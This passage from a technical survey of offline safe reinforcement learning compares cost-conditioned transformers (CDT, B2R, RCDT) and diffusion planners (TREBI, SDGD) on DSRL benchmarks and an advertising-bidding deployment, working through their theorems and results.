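CDT does less well on the full benchmark. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists results for all 38 DSRL tasks, averaged over three cost limits per task. CDT meets the limit on 21 tasks and BC-Safe on 31. CDT earns more reward on average, but BC-Safe, the simple filter, ranks higher under the benchmark's safety-first ranking.

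### How closely actual cost follows the target

If CDT did exactly what the user asked, a plot of actual cost against requested cost would be a diagonal line. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) drew this plot for trained CDT policies, with the requested reward fixed at that of the best recorded trajectory. The curves missed the diagonal because some policies incurred more cost than requested, some were too cautious and stayed far below the requested cost, and some did both at different targets.

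Wachi and colleagues also prove a result about the size of the gap. For a requested pair z of reward and cost, it is approximately

actual − requested ≈ (T² / √n) · F(z) + a small bias,

where T is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of recorded trajectories, and F is a smooth random function that averages zero. Other things being equal, four times as many trajectories would halve the main error and episodes twice as long would quadruple it. Because F can be positive or negative, the theorem allows for both overspending and excess caution. Its smoothness means that similar requests have similar errors, so a few measurements can help predict the rest, and Wachi and colleagues use this to choose targets through cautious trials in the environment. The proof assumes that actions have nearly deterministic effects and that the data cover the requested pair.

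When CDT exceeds the cost limit, the obvious fix is to request a cost below the limit. In September 2026, Haroon and Fleming tested this by training CDT on the full data for 20 DSRL tasks and trying several cost targets on each, with 100 episodes per setting. On the eight tasks where a robot must reach goals or press buttons, the limit was 25. The table gives the actual cost at each target.

| Task | Target 5 | Target 10 | Target 15 | Target 25 |
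|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| CarGoal2 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 65.2 |
| PointGoal1 | 30.3 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 35.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| PointButton1 | 100.4 | 101.0 | 104.4 | 101.2 |
| PointButton2 | 103.3 | 101.4 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| CarButton1 | 88.2 | 90.6 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| CarButton2 | 114.9 | 103.8 | 100.2 | 112.9 |

Every entry exceeds the cost limit, even when the target is one fifth of the limit. Lowering the target by 20 never lowered the cost by more than 13.1, and on three tasks the strictest target produced a higher cost than the loosest.

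Setting the target cost also controlled the actual cost on other tasks. For the swimming robot, targets of 5, 10 and 20 gave costs of 6.9, 11.4 and 21.5, which are close to the targets. On the harder circling task for the point robot, lowering the target from 25 to 5 cut the cost from 32.2 to 10.2. The five BulletSafetyGym tasks had a cost limit of 10, and a target of 2 kept all of them within it, with much higher rewards than the filtering methods earned. But actual costs at that target reached 9.4, so a user who wanted a cost of at most 10 would have needed test episodes in the environment to find that the right target was 2.

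Su and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same idea, with targets at 70, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the limit. In car circling, the normalized cost fell from 0.90 to 0.61 as the target dropped, and the reward barely changed. On one of the driving tasks, the normalized cost stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 whatever the target.

Haroon and Fleming's explanation is that CDT fits a trade-off between reward and cost that these datasets don't contain, so a lower target can't produce behaviour the data never demonstrated. But the data do contain safe behaviour. In their experiments, cloning the safe trajectories met the limit on seven of the eight goal and button tasks. The data seem to lack safe behaviour with a high reward. On CarGoal1, CDT earned a reward of about 25 and the safe clone about 10. The sweep varied only the cost target, so it doesn't show whether a lower reward target would have restored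 control over the cost.

The random layouts of these tasks probably contribute. When conditioned on high reward and low cost, CDT can reproduce the actions from a lucky episode with a clear path, even when hazards block the way. At a target cost of 25, relabelling reduced the cost from about 52 to 37 on CarGoal1 and from about 47 to 37 on PointGoal1, still above the target. Haroon and Fleming got CDT within the limit on both tasks by retraining it on a curated subset of the data.

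### Boundary-to-region supervision

Su and colleagues attribute CDT's violations to its treating reward and cost in the same way, even though a policy can miss its reward target and still be acceptable, while exceeding the cost limit makes it unacceptable. CDT also learns how to act under a given limit mainly from trajectories whose cost is near that limit, and there may be few of these. In the six-trajectory example, only C starts with a cost label of 2. A and B are also safe at a limit of 2, but their labels start at 0 and 1, so CDT learns little directly from them about what to do when a user enters 2.

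Liu and colleagues had already found that training only on trajectories near the limit works poorly. When they applied behavior cloning to those trajectories alone, the normalized cost averaged 1.14 over their five tasks and was 3.57 in drone running.

Boundary-to-Region (B2R) discards every trajectory τ whose total cost C(τ) exceeds the limit κ, then adds κ − C(τ) to every cost-to-go in each remaining trajectory. At a limit of 2, it discards D, E and F. A's cost labels rise by 2, B's rise by 1, and C's stay the same, so all three now start at 2. The return-to-go labels don't change, so a request for a reward of 60 and a cost of 2 now matches B. CDT's relabelling makes the same kind of shift, but only in extra copies made for impossible requests, while B2R shifts every trajectory it keeps. B2R also uses rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart two tokens are.

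The shifted label turns out to have a simple meaning. Cost-to-go is the total cost minus the cost so far, so

cost-to-go + κ − total cost = κ − cost so far.

This is the remaining allowance, which the program also feeds to the model during use, so B2R removes the mismatch between training on future cost and acting on an allowance. However, the label no longer contains information about future violations. Two trajectories that have incurred no cost so far get the same label, even if one is about to incur two violations. Safety therefore now depends mostly on the filter.

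Su and colleagues report the following results on DSRL, with rewards on a scale where 1 is the reference maximum.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 38 | Reward, SafetyGymnasium | Reward, BulletSafetyGym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| CDT | 21 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| B2R | 35 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

B2R stays within the cost limit on all eight goal and button tasks, while CDT exceeds it on every one. Some of that safety comes from making less progress on the tasks, with reward falling from 0.53 under CDT to 0.19 on PointButton1 and B2R scoring only −0.01 on CarButton2. The gain is clearest in driving, where B2R earns four times the reward of BC-Safe, although both methods learn only from safe trajectories. B2R's three failures are all on circling tasks, where the most rewarding path leads outside the safe region.

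Su and colleagues removed one component at a time on a subset of nine tasks. Without the shift, cost rose on nearly all of them and reward stayed the same. Without the filter, cost rose markedly and results varied more between random seeds. They also tried other ways to make every trajectory start at κ. Multiplying the labels instead of shifting them sometimes raised reward but caused more violations. Inserting fictitious costs at random steps worked surprisingly well, which suggests the exact timing of the cost labels matters less than giving every safe trajectory the same starting value.

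Discarding the unsafe trajectories can leave little to learn from. With 5 per cent of the safe trajectories, B2R's normalized cost was 2.50 in ball circling and 2.37 in drone circling. With 20 per cent, both tasks were back within the limit. Performance didn't degrade smoothly on at least one driving task, though Su and colleagues describe the decline as graceful. That task was safe with 5 per cent of the safe data, had a cost of 2.57 with 20 per cent and was safe again with 50 per cent.

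B2R's larger drawback is that it gives up the flexibility that made CDT attractive. Its main results use a separate filter and a separate model for each limit. In a trial on three tasks, Su and colleagues trained one model on combined data prepared for limits of 10, 20 and 40. It met the limit in eight of nine cases, as did the single-limit models, but it made little use of looser limits. In ball circling, raising the limit from 10 to 40 increased the actual cost only from about 9 to about 16, and the reward from 0.68 to 0.73.

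B2R also comes with a theorem. If the average cost stays at least m below the limit, the probability of keeping within the limit over T steps is at least

1 − exp(−m² / (2 T c²)),

where c is the largest possible cost of one step. The margin m has to absorb the model's errors in anticipating costs. Even the best case gives little assurance at the benchmark's limits. With a limit of 20, an episode of 1,000 steps and costs of at most 1, the margin can't exceed 20, and the formula guarantees safety with a probability of only 18 per cent. The case for B2R therefore rests on its experiments.

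### Weights and a cost penalty

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, focus on combinations of reward and cost that are rare in the data. They prove that, with unlimited data and a perfectly trained CDT, the gap between a requested value and the actual average is at most proportional to

ε · (1/α + 2) · T².

Here ε is the probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest share, across starting points, of recorded episodes that exactly match the requested reward and cost. The bracket equals 4 when α is one half and 102 when α is one in a hundred, which makes the bound about 25 times looser.

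The requirement applies to every starting state, which makes it hard to meet in tasks with random layouts. A reward of 20 with a cost of 5 may be easy to achieve when the path is clear and impossible when hazards surround the goal, yet the user enters the same two numbers each time. As printed, the inequality limits only how far the cost can fall below the requested value, but for safety it matters more how far the cost can exceed it. The same argument should apply to the excess if one counts avoided cost instead of incurred cost.

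Their method, RCDT, keeps CDT's four tokens and adds three terms to its training. The first is a weight on each trajectory,

W(τ) = exp(a · R(τ)) · sigmoid(g · (c₀ − C(τ))),

where a and g are settings, c₀ is a reference cost, and the sigmoid is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With g = 1 and c₀ = 10, the cost factor is 0.99 for a trajectory that costs 5, 0.5 for one that costs 10 and 0.007 for one that costs 15. Unlike B2R's filter, this keeps the risky trajectories in training, though most of them count for little. A sufficiently high reward can still outweigh the cost factor, so the balance depends on a and g.

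The weights alone could make the policy overly cautious, so RCDT also trains a Q-function for reward and steers the model towards actions with high estimated reward. It trains a second Q-function for cost and penalizes actions with high estimated cost. RCDT adjusts the size of this penalty in the same way as the multiplier λ, but with a reference level in place of the cost limit.

This brings back the offline cost estimate that CDT was designed to avoid, and an estimate that is too low will again weaken the penalty. The damage may be smaller because the model still mainly imitates recorded actions, so it has less freedom to exploit errors in the estimate. The reference levels also favour behaviour near one chosen cost, although the user can set other limits later. Bai and colleagues evaluated one trained policy per task at several limits on DSRL. They report consistently better trade-offs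 between reward and cost than the baselines, including under strict limits.

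## TREBI, a diffusion planner steered by cost predictions

CDT and B2R give the cost label to the model that generates the actions. TREBI, a diffusion planner that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead uses the labels to train a separate network that predicts a trajectory's total cost. Another network predicts its total reward. The trajectory model itself learns only from recorded states and actions, so on its own it generates behaviour like that in the dataset, safe or unsafe. When the agent acts, the two predictions steer the trajectory model towards plans that earn a high reward within the cost limit.

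TREBI stands for Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference, where the budget is the cost limit. Lin and colleagues designed it for settings where the limit changes too often for retraining, such as an advertising platform whose customers each set their own. The program only compares the limit with the predicted cost and doesn't feed it to any of the three networks, so a user can change the limit at any step.

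### The target distribution

Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under the recorded behaviour, and q(τ) its probability under the planner. Lin and colleagues look for the q with the highest average reward that meets two conditions. Every trajectory it can produce must cost at most κ, and q must stay close to p:

D(q‖p) = E_q[log q(τ) − log p(τ)] ≤ ε.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if q and p are identical, and infinite if q can produce a trajectory that p never produces.

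To find the best q, put a price μ on each unit of divergence. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one safe trajectory to another can't improve the result, so the quantity

R(τ) − μ[log q(τ) − log p(τ)]

must have the same value for every safe trajectory. Solving for q gives

q(τ) = p(τ) exp(αR(τ)) / Z if C(τ) ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise,

where α = 1/μ and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, remove every trajectory over the limit and reweight the rest by reward. A low price on divergence means a large α and a strong preference for high rewards.

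Suppose the six trajectories from the DSRL section are equally common in the data, the limit is 2 and α is 0.1.

| Trajectory | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total reward | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 80 | 90 |
| Share in the data | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Share after removing unsafe trajectories | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
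| Share after reweighting by reward | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average reward of the safe trajectories is 50 before reweighting and about 56 after it.

As with CDT, episodes that were safe only by luck can mislead the planner. If a shortcut leads to a collision in half of the recorded attempts, removing the episodes with collisions makes the shortcut look safe under q, but an agent that takes it will still collide half the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing over trajectories is strictly equivalent to optimizing a policy only if every action has a fixed outcome. When outcomes are random, the cap on divergence limits the error but doesn't remove it.

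### How many safe trajectories the data must contain

The safe distribution closest to the recorded behaviour keeps the safe trajectories in their original proportions and scales them up to fill the whole. If a share P of the recorded behaviour is safe, each safe trajectory becomes 1/P times as likely, and the divergence is log(1/P). A solution therefore exists only if log(1/P) is at most ε, or

P ≥ exp(−ε).

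If 5 per cent of the recorded behaviour is safe, restricting the planner to safe trajectories makes each one 20 times as likely. ε must therefore be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. At that minimum, the planner can only reproduce the safe trajectories in their original proportions, and it needs a larger ε to favour the rewarding ones. If 1 per cent is safe, the minimum rises to 4.6.

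Lin and colleagues call this condition mild because recordings usually come from several policies with varied costs. A large enough ε satisfies it whenever the data contain any safe behaviour, but a larger ε also weakens the theory. When actions have random outcomes, their bound on the error in a policy's expected reward contains the factor √(Tε/2), where T is the maximum episode length. Once this factor exceeds 1, the bound is larger than the largest possible error. With 5 per cent safe data, ε is about 3, so the factor exceeds 1 for every episode length and the bound gives no information about reward in a random environment.

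Lin and colleagues found it hard to calculate which α corresponds to a given ε and limit, so their implementation never sets ε and instead fixes α at 0.1 for all tasks and limits. It therefore doesn't check whether the data contain enough safe behaviour for the limit a user enters. The agent also replans as it goes, so it needs safe continuations from each state it reaches. A dataset with many safe episodes may have few that start from a dangerous position.

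### One sampling step

TREBI generates plans with the Diffuser model of Janner and colleagues, which can sample approximately from p(τ) multiplied by another function, provided that function is smooth. The cutoff at κ isn't smooth. It gives every unsafe trajectory the same weight of zero, so it offers no direction in which to improve an unsafe plan. Lin and colleagues replace the cutoff with a finite penalty n and weight each trajectory by exp(α · score), where

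score(τ) = R(τ) − n · max(0, C(τ) − κ).

A larger n makes unsafe trajectories less likely. In the six-trajectory example, they have 93 per cent of the probability with n = 1, 10 per cent with n = 20, and less than 0.001 per cent with n = 100. But a very large n makes the function almost as abrupt as the original cutoff. In a pendulum-balancing task, raising n to 10,000 worsened both reward and safety. The main experiments use n = 100 or n = 1,000.

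TREBI keeps Diffuser's denoising loop and adds steering. At each step of the loop, the program does the following:

1. The cost network predicts the total cost of the noisy plan, and the program compares it with the remaining allowance z.
2. If the prediction is at most z, the steering direction is g = α∇R. If it is more than z, the direction is g = α(∇R − n∇C). The gradients ∇R and ∇C show how the predicted reward and cost would change with each number in the plan.
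3. The trajectory model proposes an average m for the next, slightly cleaner plan. The program moves it to m + Σg, where Σ is the noise variance at this step, and draws the next plan around that point.

This technique is called classifier guidance. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) developed it in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, using the gradients of an image classifier to improve the quality of generated images while reducing their variety. TREBI's networks predict a number instead of a class, but they steer generation in the same way.

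For example, one number in a plan might be a car's speed at a future step. The trajectory model outputs an average of 1.200 for it, and Σ = 0.01, α = 0.1 and n = 100. Near this speed, predicted reward rises by 3 per unit of speed and predicted cost rises by 0.5. If the predicted cost is 14 and the allowance is 10, g is 0.1 × (3 − 50) = −4.7, which lowers the average to 1.153. If the predicted cost is 9, g is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which raises the average to 1.203.

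The push towards safety stops once the predicted cost falls to the allowance, and from then on only reward steers the plan. This leaves no margin for prediction error. If the allowance is 10 and the network underestimates cost by 3, the push stops at a true cost of 13.

The program generates several plans at once, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds the allowance, and chooses the remaining plan with the highest predicted reward. This filter adds a second safeguard, but it relies on the same cost network. The selection may also favour plans whose cost the network underestimates, particularly where risky behaviour earns more reward.

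### Updating the allowance

After the agent carries out the first action and incurs a cost c, the program updates the allowance:

z ← (z − c) / γ.

The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. With γ = 1, the update is the same subtraction as in CDT. With γ = 0.99, an allowance of 10 becomes (10 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 9.09 after a cost of 1. Dividing by γ adjusts the remaining allowance for the next step, where a cost counts slightly less against the original limit. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues had derived the same update in *Sauté RL* (2022) for online learning, where the agent receives the remaining allowance as part of its state.

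Because of discounting, an agent that starts carefully may later incur an undiscounted total well above the limit. With γ = 0.99, an allowance of 10 grows to about 27 after 100 steps without a violation. Lin and colleagues use this value in their walking and running tasks and γ = 1 in the other simulations.

TREBI also avoids CDT's problem with negative allowances. Any plan with a non-negative predicted cost exceeds a negative allowance, so the cost gradient stays active.

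### The cost bound and its limits

In theory, every trajectory drawn from the target distribution meets the limit with probability one, as judged by costs estimated from the data. True costs may differ. Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a trajectory's true cost satisfies

C(τ) ≤ κ + Σ_t γ^t · k / √N(s_t, a_t).

Here N is the number of times the data contain the state-action pair at step t, and k is a constant that depends on the cost function and on δ. The bound loosens as the data become sparser. For example, if a plan has 32 steps, with k = 1, γ = 1 and step costs of at most 1, and every state-action pair occurs 100 times in the data, the true cost can exceed the limit by at most 3.2. If each pair occurs four times, the maximum excess is 16. If each occurs once, it is 32, which is also the maximum total cost of the plan.

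A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never repeats exactly the same state and action, so most counts are 0 or 1, and the bound is infinite when the count is 0. The formula is therefore weaker evidence that any particular plan will stay within its limit than that familiar plans are safer.

Compliance is also guaranteed only for an ideal planner that samples exactly from the target distribution. TREBI uses a finite penalty, learned predictors and an approximate sampling rule. *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that earlier rules of this kind, including Diffuser's, are inexact and may not converge to the intended distribution.

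The problem arises with noisy intermediate plans, because a half-denoised plan can still turn into many different finished plans. A network trained on squared error learns to predict their average cost. If a noisy plan is equally likely to become a plan with cost 0 or one with cost 20, the average is 10. At a cost limit of 10, the cost gradient therefore stays off, although half the possible outcomes would exceed the limit. Exact guidance would weight each finished plan by its own score before averaging, so it would push towards the safe outcome. Lu and colleagues train a network to estimate this guidance and prove that the estimate converges with unlimited data and model capacity.

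### Simulated tasks

Lin and colleagues tested TREBI on seven simulated tasks, using data from policies trained without a safety constraint. For four of the tasks (balancing a pendulum, reaching with a robot arm, driving a car in circles and rolling a ball to a goal), they trained an online agent to maximize reward and kept its training experience as the dataset. The pendulum and arm datasets contain 20,000 steps each, and the car and ball datasets a million each. For the other three tasks, which involve walking and running robots, they used D4RL recordings and set the cost of each step equal to the robot's speed.

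Some of these costs carry more information than DSRL's zeros and ones. The pendulum's cost peaks at 25 degrees from upright and falls off gradually on both sides, so it shows how close each state is to the worst angle. Graded labels should be easier for the cost network to learn, because a small change in the plan changes the true cost by a small amount.

The highest cost limit in each task was the average cost of unconstrained behaviour, and the others were 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent of it. The experiments compared TREBI with four methods based on estimates of future reward and cost. BCQ-Lag and CPQ need retraining for every limit. BCORLE(λ) and BCQ-Sauté handle many limits with one policy, which receives the multiplier λ or the remaining allowance as part of the state. Each method ran for 60 episodes per limit, with three random seeds.

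TREBI broke the limit less often than the other methods overall and earned a competitive reward. Lin and colleagues plotted the spread of episode costs as well as the average, which suits a method that aims to keep every episode within the limit. The other methods' costs varied widely, with serious violations at low limits. For the hopping and walking robots, TREBI kept nearly every episode within the limit when the limit was at least 60 per cent of the unconstrained cost. At 40 and 20 per cent, on some datasets, no method kept even its average cost within the limit.

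The coverage condition could explain this, because data from agents that ignored cost contains few safe examples when the limit is one fifth of the usual cost. At low limits, TREBI did better with the D4RL datasets that had the lowest rewards. Lin and colleagues point out that these datasets contain more low-cost trajectories, since faster robots earn more reward and incur more cost. The comparison supports the coverage explanation, but the datasets also differ in how varied their behaviour is, which could account for some of the difference.

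Planning is slow because every decision requires a full round of denoising. On one running task, replanning every four steps instead of every step slightly lowered the reward and caused few additional violations. Most plans covered 32 steps, although episodes could last up to 1,000. On the pendulum task, longer plans improved both reward and safety.

Later tests on DSRL were much less favourable. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) includes results for TREBI on 26 tasks, with strict cost limits of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other simulators. TREBI met the limit on five tasks, and its normalized cost averaged 1.36 in SafetyGymnasium, 2.45 in BulletSafetyGym and 3.18 in MetaDrive. Scarce safe data at such strict limits may explain part of this, but the cost network may also contribute. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline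 Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that predicted and true costs correlated only weakly and unstably on several DSRL tasks. They list TREBI as safe on 15 of 38 tasks.

### Bidding for advertisements at Meituan

Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company that supported the research and employed several of its authors, has also used TREBI in a commercial system that bids for advertising slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a maximum daily payment and a target return on investment, measured as the value of sales per unit of payment. The system tries to maximize the advertisers' total payments while meeting their targets.

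Safety here is a financial constraint, which is violated when an advertiser's sales fall short of the target. Each trajectory consists of one advertiser's successful bids in a day. For each slot, the system calculates a basic bid from the expected sales value and the target return, and the planner chooses a multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5. If a slot should bring in sales worth 0.60 and the target return is 3, the basic bid is 0.20, and the planner can bid between 0.10 and 0.30.

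Lin and colleagues fit this into the usual framework by defining the cost of a successful bid as minus the value of the resulting sales. With a target return of 3 and a maximum payment of 100, the limit is −300, so sales must exceed 300 by the end of the day. The bidder starts in violation of the constraint and can meet it only as sales accumulate, whereas a robot starts with its full cost allowance and uses it up. The theory above defines costs as non-negative, so as stated it does not cover this application.

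The formula also divides sales by the maximum payment instead of the amount spent. If the maximum is 100, an advertiser who spends 50 and sells 200 has a return of 4, above the target of 3, but still violates the constraint because the formula gives 2. Spending more can therefore help meet the constraint, so reward and safety may conflict less here than in the robot tasks.

The training data contained about 1.9 billion bidding records from 42,376 advertisers over one month. Unlike the simulation data, they came from policies designed to respect the constraint. BCORLE(λ) had handled 60 per cent of the advertisers, and two other methods had handled 20 per cent each. Lin and colleagues then ran TREBI and four baselines on the live platform for ten days, switching each advertiser between methods to keep differences between advertisers from distorting the comparison. They evaluated about 486 million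 records from 29,660 advertisers.

| Method | Limits covered in training | Total payments relative to BCQ-Lag | Trajectories in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREBI | Limit not used | +7.15% | 14.69% |
| BCORLE(λ) | Many | +1.55% | 18.66% |
| CPQ | One | −0.76% | 20.75% |
| BCQ-Sauté | Many | −2.55% | 21.49% |
| BCQ-Lag | One | 0 | 22.94% |

TREBI had the highest payments and the fewest violations, but two of the baselines, CPQ and BCQ-Lag, were at a disadvantage. Budgets on the platform ranged from 20 to about 2,000, and retraining for each was impractical, so Lin and colleagues trained these two only once, at the average budget in the data. BCORLE(λ) is a fairer comparison because it can adapt to different limits and was already in use on the platform. TREBI had about a fifth fewer violations than BCORLE(λ) and about 5.5 per cent higher payments.

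TREBI is designed to keep every trajectory within its limit, but about one in seven still missed its target. Every method had violations, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the platform's size and the wide variation in budgets. Sales also depend on customers' choices, which the planner can't control, so some advertisers might miss an ambitious target under any bidding policy.

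## Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion, conditioned on a cost limit

Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), which Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has the same target distribution as TREBI. This distribution consists of the recorded trajectories whose cost is within the limit κ, reweighted by reward. TREBI steers a diffusion model towards it with two predictors, one for cost and one for reward. SDGD keeps the reward predictor but conditions the diffusion model on the cost limit instead of using a cost predictor.

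The argument for treating reward and the cost limit separately is that only reward has a useful gradient. Reward changes gradually as a plan changes, so its gradient shows how to improve the plan. The cost limit is a cutoff, so SDGD's diffusion model learns directly what trajectories within the limit look like.

### A limit instead of an exact cost

A trajectory with a total cost of 2 is a training example for an input of 2 in CDT, and for every limit of 2 or more in SDGD. One way to train a model of the second kind is to pair each trajectory with random limits at or above its cost. The table applies both approaches to the six trajectories from the earlier sections, whose costs are 0 (A), 1 (B), 2 (C), 3 (D), 4 (E) and 6 (F).

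| Value the user enters | Examples with exactly that cost | Examples at or below that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | C | A, B, C |
| 4 | E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 5 | None | A, B, C, D, E |
| 6 | F | All six |

Su and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for B2R. They call it boundary supervision if the model learns only from trajectories whose remaining cost is close to the label, and region supervision if it learns from all those below the label. In their simplified driving example, a car earns more reward at higher speeds but incurs a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on recordings at a speed of 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. B2R also learned from slower driving and stayed smoothly below 10. However, B2R prepares its data for one limit at a time, while SDGD trains a single model for many limits.

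Conditioning on a cost limit doesn't steer the planner towards plans with costs near that limit, because low-cost trajectories satisfy every limit. In the example, the trajectories that satisfy a limit of 6 have an average cost of only 2.7. If a riskier plan within the limit would have a higher reward, the reward gradient has to move the planner towards it.

### Classifier-free guidance

SDGD strengthens the condition with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed for image generation. During training, the program hides the label at random with a fixed probability, so one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each sampling step, the program combines the two predictions:

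ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(τ, κ) − w · ε(τ, no limit).

Here τ is the noisy plan, ε is the predicted noise and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0, the formula gives the ordinary conditional prediction. A larger w amplifies the cost limit's effect on the prediction. For example, suppose the network predicts noise of 0.30 in the plan's value for a car's speed without a cost limit, and 0.50 with a cost limit of 10. The combined prediction is 0.70 at w = 1 and 1.30 at w = 4, so the program lowers the speed further. If the cost limit is so loose that every recording meets it, the two predictions should be the same, and w has no effect.

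Bayes' rule gives this a simple interpretation. If both predictions were perfect, the guidance would multiply the probability of each noisy plan by

P(final cost ≤ κ | noisy plan)^w.

Suppose two noisy plans are otherwise equally likely, but one has a 90 per cent chance of ending within the limit and the other has a 50 per cent chance. With w = 1, guidance makes the safer plan 1.8 times as likely as the other, and with w = 4, about 10 times as likely. This guidance still favours the safer plan when both plans' average predicted costs are within the limit, whereas TREBI's cost gradient is then zero for both, even if half of a plan's possible outcomes exceed the limit.

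Real networks make errors, and Ho and Salimans warn that the difference between two learned predictions isn't generally the gradient of any classifier, so the formula has no guarantee. They also show that stronger guidance reduces variety. In a toy example with three classes, raising w moved each class's samples away from the other classes and into smaller regions. With a cost limit, stronger guidance would similarly produce plans that stay further from the limit and resemble one another more.

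Chen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of w and the reward strength α in simulated driving. Each cell shows the normalized reward, then the normalized cost.

| | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.11 |
| α = 0.02 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.16 |
| α = 0.04 | 0.49, 0.78 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.18 |
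| α = 0.08 | 0.51, 1.84 | 0.46, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.21 |

Only the combination of the weakest cost guidance and the strongest reward guidance exceeded the cost limit. At α = 0.08, raising w from 1 to 8 cut the cost by almost 90% and the reward by about 40%. The paper also gives the formula as w · ε(τ, κ) + (1 − w) · ε(τ, no limit), in which w = 1 means no extra guidance, so anyone reproducing these settings would need to check which definition of w applies.

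### How reward gradients raise cost

After applying the cost condition, SDGD moves each noisy plan slightly in the direction that raises its predicted reward. This can undo some of the safety gained from the condition, because in many recordings the most rewarding behaviour is also the most dangerous, as with trajectories E and F in the example. A predictor trained on such data links high reward to features such as speed, which also raise cost, so following its gradient raises both.

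Chen and colleagues counter this by changing the rewards from which the predictor learns. The planner carries out only the first f steps of each plan before it plans again, so it can't take back a violation in those steps, but it may still avoid later ones. Their method, Feasible Trajectory Relabeling, subtracts a large penalty M from the reward of any trajectory with a violation in its first f steps:

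new reward = R(τ) − M · h(τ),

where h(τ) is 1 if such a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. The five-step episode from the first section has costs of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. With f = 1 it keeps its reward, and with f = 2 it gets the penalty. The states, the actions and the diffusion model's training stay the same.

The penalty M should be large enough that any trajectory with an early violation ranks below every trajectory without one. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a plan covers 32 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99, the total discounted reward is at most about 27.5, so M must exceed that.

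In tests without relabelling, stronger reward guidance raised the reward but pushed the cost above the limit. With relabelling, the planner stayed within the limit, and larger values of f made it more cautious. Some of this caution may be unnecessary, because the penalty doesn't depend on the limit. For example, a plan that enters a hazard zone for one step gets the full penalty even if the user allows a cost of 10.

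### The alignment assumption

Chen and colleagues also analyse the effect of relabelling mathematically. They compare two plans generated from the same initial noise and the same random draws, one guided by the original rewards and the other by the relabelled ones. The analysis replaces h with a smooth approximation, so that it has a gradient, and defines

A = ∫ k_s ⟨∇C, ∇h⟩ ds,

where s runs over the denoising process and k_s is a factor that depends on s. The product ⟨∇C, ∇h⟩ is positive if changes that make an early violation more likely also raise the plan's total cost. The alignment assumption is that A is at least some positive number Γ with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this assumption, with the same probability,

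cost with relabelling ≤ cost without relabelling − ηMΓ + e,

where η measures how strongly the reward guidance changes the plan and e bounds the error of the approximation.

The assumption is plausible because early violations are part of the total cost. It could fail where avoiding one violation now leads to several later, for instance if a robot swerves around a small hazard into a larger one.

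Even if the assumption holds, the result only compares the planner's cost under the original and relabelled rewards. If the original rewards lead to a cost of 15, ηMΓ is 3 and e is 1, relabelling brings the cost down to at most 13, which could still exceed a limit of 10. The proof also treats reward guidance as a small disturbance, which is hard to reconcile with a penalty chosen to outweigh every possible reward. A larger M increases the reduction term ηMΓ, but it probably increases the error e too.

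### Testing the division of roles

Chen and colleagues found a weak correlation between predicted and true costs, which is the main evidence against steering with a cost predictor. An unreliable prediction can switch TREBI's cost gradient on or off at the wrong moment. Part of the weakness is unavoidable, because early in denoising a plan is almost pure noise and contains little information about its final cost. The same problem must affect SDGD's reward predictor, but an error there mainly reduces reward, provided that relabelling has weakened the link between reward and cost.

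A more direct test swapped the roles by conditioning on the reward and using a cost predictor for the gradient. The table gives the normalized reward and cost at a cost limit of 10.

| Task | Cost, swapped roles | Cost, SDGD | Reward, swapped roles | Reward, SDGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 2.01 | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| CarButton2 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Hopper velocity | 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
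| Car running | 3.84 | 0.03 | 2.18 | 0.97 |
| Drone running | 9.38 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

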